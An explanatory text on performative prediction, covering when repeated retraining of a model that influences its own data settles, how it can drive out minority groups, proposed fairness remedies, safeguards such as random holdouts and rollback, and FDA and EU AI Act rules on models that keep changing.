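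In other cases, the optimal model is better for everyone, and settling for a stable one loses accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and gives conditions under which a company can minimise the performative risk directly. This takes more information than finding a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it has produced, but to check that it is optimal, the team would have to know what data every other possible model would produce.

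### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/L

The sensitivity ε is the largest change in the data per unit change in θ, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other). The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. The smoothness L is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ.

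In the example, γ and L are both 2. If θ rises by 0.1, 5% of cases move from value 0 to value 1, so ε is 0.5. The condition holds, and the distance halves each round, as it did above. If the multiplier were 0.9, halving the distance would take between six and seven rounds.

Now suppose that users react more strongly, and B's next share is −0.25 + 1.5θ, kept between 0 and 1. A model of 0.5 is still stable, because it produces a share of 0.5. But a model of 0.51 produces a share of 0.515, and retraining on that gives 0.5225 and then about 0.534. The distance from 0.5 grows by half each time, and after ten rounds B makes up the whole population. Starting from 0.49, A would make up the whole population instead, so a small chance difference in the first sample decides which group the service loses.

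If the sensitivity ε reaches γ/L, convergence is no longer guaranteed, though retraining may still settle. The guarantee also requires strong convexity. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case without it in which the model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to it. Neural networks usually lack strong convexity, so the theorem gives little assurance about them. The guarantee for finite samples requires ε to be below half of γ/L, and it ensures only that the model gets close to the stable one.

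The theory also bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Mε/γ, where M is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the first example, the actual distance is 0.4 and the bound is 1, which adds no information because θ must lie between 0 and 1.

A team will rarely know these constants, but it can measure how far the model moves at each retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two retrainings are enough to estimate the response if it is linear. In the first example, the model moves by 0.05 and then by 0.025, a ratio of 0.5. The stable model is therefore 0.5 + 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A ratio above 1 would mean that each retraining moves the model further than the last.

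The estimate needs a lot of data, because a share measured on 1,000 cases is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points and the second movement here is only 2.5 points. An external change during the same months would also distort the ratio.

### Stable models that drive a group out

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the current model. In the retention model described earlier, the data also depend on who was already using the service. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) study this more general case in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* and find that retraining can settle on a model that serves only one group.

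In one of their examples, group A has the value 1 and group B the value 0, and they start with 70% and 30% of users. Each round, A's share changes by 0.1 × (B's loss − A's loss). If θ equals A's current share, B's loss in the first round is 0.49 and A's is 0.09, so A's share rises by four percentage points to 74%. Over the next four rounds it rises to 79%, 85%, 91% and almost 100%, and B disappears. The final model is stable, and its average loss is zero only because no users from B remain.

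Retraining can also settle on an unfair model even when the groups' shares of the population never change. In another example, people are qualified if they score at least 0.5, and both groups start with the same distribution of scores. Members of A, who make up 70% of the population, can raise their scores much more easily than members of B. Retraining raises the pass mark to exclude unqualified members of A, and the mark settles at 0.625. The model is then 100% accurate for A and 88% accurate for B. Its errors on B are all wrongful rejections, which affect about a quarter of B's qualified members.

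Jin and colleagues propose to minimise

average loss + ρ × Σ p_k R_k²

where p_k is group k's current share, R_k its risk and ρ the strength of the penalty. Squaring the risks makes a high loss in one group count for more than moderate losses in several. A second version squares each case's loss and so needs no group labels. A third multiplies each group's training weight by 1 + ρ × its loss in the previous round.

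They prove that these methods settle on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough. A stronger penalty requires a weaker response. If L equals γ and no loss exceeds 1, the reweighting method requires a sensitivity below 1/(2 + ρ), which is one third when ρ is 1 and one seventh when ρ is 5. Their measure of sensitivity also includes how much of this round's mix carries over to the next. A service that keeps 90% of its users every month will usually fail the condition, because most of any imbalance remains a month later.

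The remedies do not stop group B from shrinking in the researchers' own example. With ρ = 1 and shares of 70% for A and 30% for B, reweighting lowers the model from 0.7 to about 0.65, so A gains three points that round instead of four. When both groups have the same loss, all three methods still favour the larger group, so A keeps growing. Raising ρ to 5 makes the reweighted model jump between about 0.5 and 0.7.

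Jin and colleagues simulated a gentler rule, in which each group kept a minimum share and its past share mattered less. Under this rule, the remedies reduced the gaps in both loss and group share, and stronger penalties reduced them more. The tests used synthetic data, credit records and handwritten digits, but people's responses were simulated in all of them. With a small neural network, some versions never stabilized.

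The researchers also argue that repeated DRO can fail to settle. In their example, the groups have values of 1 and −1, and the group at 1 starts with 40% of users. The worst allowed mix gives that group 60%, so the fitted model is 0.2. This model attracts more users from the group at 1, whose real share rises to 60%, and the next model is −0.2.

But this procedure finds the worst mix for the old model and then fits a new model to that mix, whereas DRO chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss. In this example, DRO would choose θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1, and the model would stay there. The example is a good reason to be careful about reweighting by last month's losses, but it is not evidence against DRO.

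### When outside causes also change the data

In real deployments, the model is seldom the only thing that changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture. A fraction w of cases comes from a source that the model does not influence, and the rest respond to the model. The condition for retraining to keep up becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − w)L)

so a larger uninfluenced part allows a stronger response in the rest.

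Take the unstable example, in which B's next share was −0.25 + 1.5θ, and suppose that 40% of cases are outside the model's influence and divide equally between A and B. B's next share is then

0.6 × (−0.25 + 1.5θ) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9θ

The stable model is still 0.5, but a model that starts at 0.51 now moves to 0.509 and then slowly back to 0.5. Retraining would settle with any uninfluenced part larger than a third.

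The model's influence can still magnify an outside change. If B's share of the uninfluenced cases rises from 50% to 52%, the stable model moves from 0.5 to 0.58. A team that saw B's overall share rise by eight points might look for a large outside cause, even though the rise came from a two-point change in less than half of the data.

Lee and Zrnic tested their theory with credit records of 30,000 people and simulated responses. Enlarging the part of the population that the model did not influence made retraining more accurate relative to the stable model when that part stayed the same, but less accurate when it changed at random every round, because each new model was fitted to a population that had since changed. Frequent retraining therefore suits slow changes better than erratic ones.

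Hardt reaches a more optimistic conclusion about strong influence. He assumes that an outcome depends partly on a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's prediction. For example, a platform that predicts a long watch time shows the video more prominently, so people watch it longer.

Suppose a video's quality alone earns it one minute of viewing, and each minute the model predicts adds another 1.5. Repeated retraining raises a prediction of one minute to 2.5, then 4.75, and so on without limit. Regularisation, here a penalty on large predictions, can stop this growth. If it halves each new prediction, predictions settle at two minutes. A video of twice the quality settles at four, so the ranking still follows quality even though each predicted minute adds more viewing than each minute of quality.

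The predictions are wrong, though. A prediction of two minutes leads to four minutes of viewing. That may not matter for a ranking, but it does for a classifier whose scores have to be true probabilities. The ranking can also be unfair if the model influences some groups more than others. Suppose two videos are of equal quality, but each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing for one and 0.5 for the other. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 0.67 minutes.

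Changes in group shares do not affect Hardt's result, provided that no kind of input disappears, because his model has unlimited data and can fit each kind of input separately. In the examples with groups A and B, a single number had to fit both groups, so it fit the larger one better. Real classifiers fall between these two cases.

His analysis also covers language models trained partly on text from earlier versions. If each round uses 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the error falls to 12% of its initial value after 20 rounds. If the developers instead keep all the old text and add the same mixture each round, 77% of the error remains (assuming all batches are the same size). A classifier trained on its own predicted labels faces a similar problem, so its team should mark those labels and discard them at each retraining. Human labels remain useful as long as their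 meaning stays the same.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A company can keep a random fraction of people on a fixed rule that ignores the model. These cases show what the data would look like without the model's influence. In the earlier lending example, a loan to an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying loses $100 on average. If the lender would normally reject 1,000 such applicants, lending to a random 5% of them would cost about $5,000 and provide 50 labels it would otherwise never get. In a hospital, ignoring the model may harm patients, so the fixed rule has to be ordinary good care.

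Five per cent may be enough to measure the model's influence but too little to keep retraining stable. In the unstable example, stability required more than a third of the data to be free of the model's influence. The company could increase the weight of the 5% until it made up 40% of the training data, but each of those cases would then count about 13 times as much as any other, and a few unusual cases could distort the model.

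**Extra sampling of shrinking groups.** If B has fallen to 5% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 labeled cases will contain about 50 from B. Labeling 500 from each group instead gives the new model about ten times as many examples from B, but loses some precision for A. Extra sampling cannot recover people who have already left, and those who remain may be the easiest to serve.

Suppose B has 500 users, and the classifier errs on 30% of cases from half of them and 10% from the other half. If each month 30% of those remaining in the first half and 10% in the second leave, and nobody joins, B's average error falls from 20% to 13.6% in six months, though the classifier has not improved. Retraining on the remaining users would favour the half that is easier to classify. The team can keep the departed users' labelled cases in the training data and compare their error rates before they left with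 those of users who stayed. This means storing personal data about former customers, which privacy law may limit and some of them will not want.

So that it can return to the old model if needed, the team should keep that model with its cut-offs and data-processing code, run it alongside the new one for a while, and practise the switch. This takes computing and staff time. Restoring the old model does not immediately restore the old mix of users. In the earlier example, a new version left the service with 2,500 users in A and 400 in B. After a return to the old version, B would need about six months to climb back above a sixth of all users, and until then average-loss retraining would select the new version again. The team should therefore also pause automatic retraining, or give B a fixed weight until its numbers recover.

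### Rules for models that keep changing

Legal rules can restrict when a company may retrain a model. Subasri and colleagues write that regulation does not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. A 2022 US law addresses part of this problem by letting the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. A hospital supplier that wants to retrain when a shift test raises an alarm would have to settle its data, tests and acceptance limits in advance.

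Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. It is less clear whether this covers a model that its team retrains occasionally and leaves fixed in between.

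The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system.
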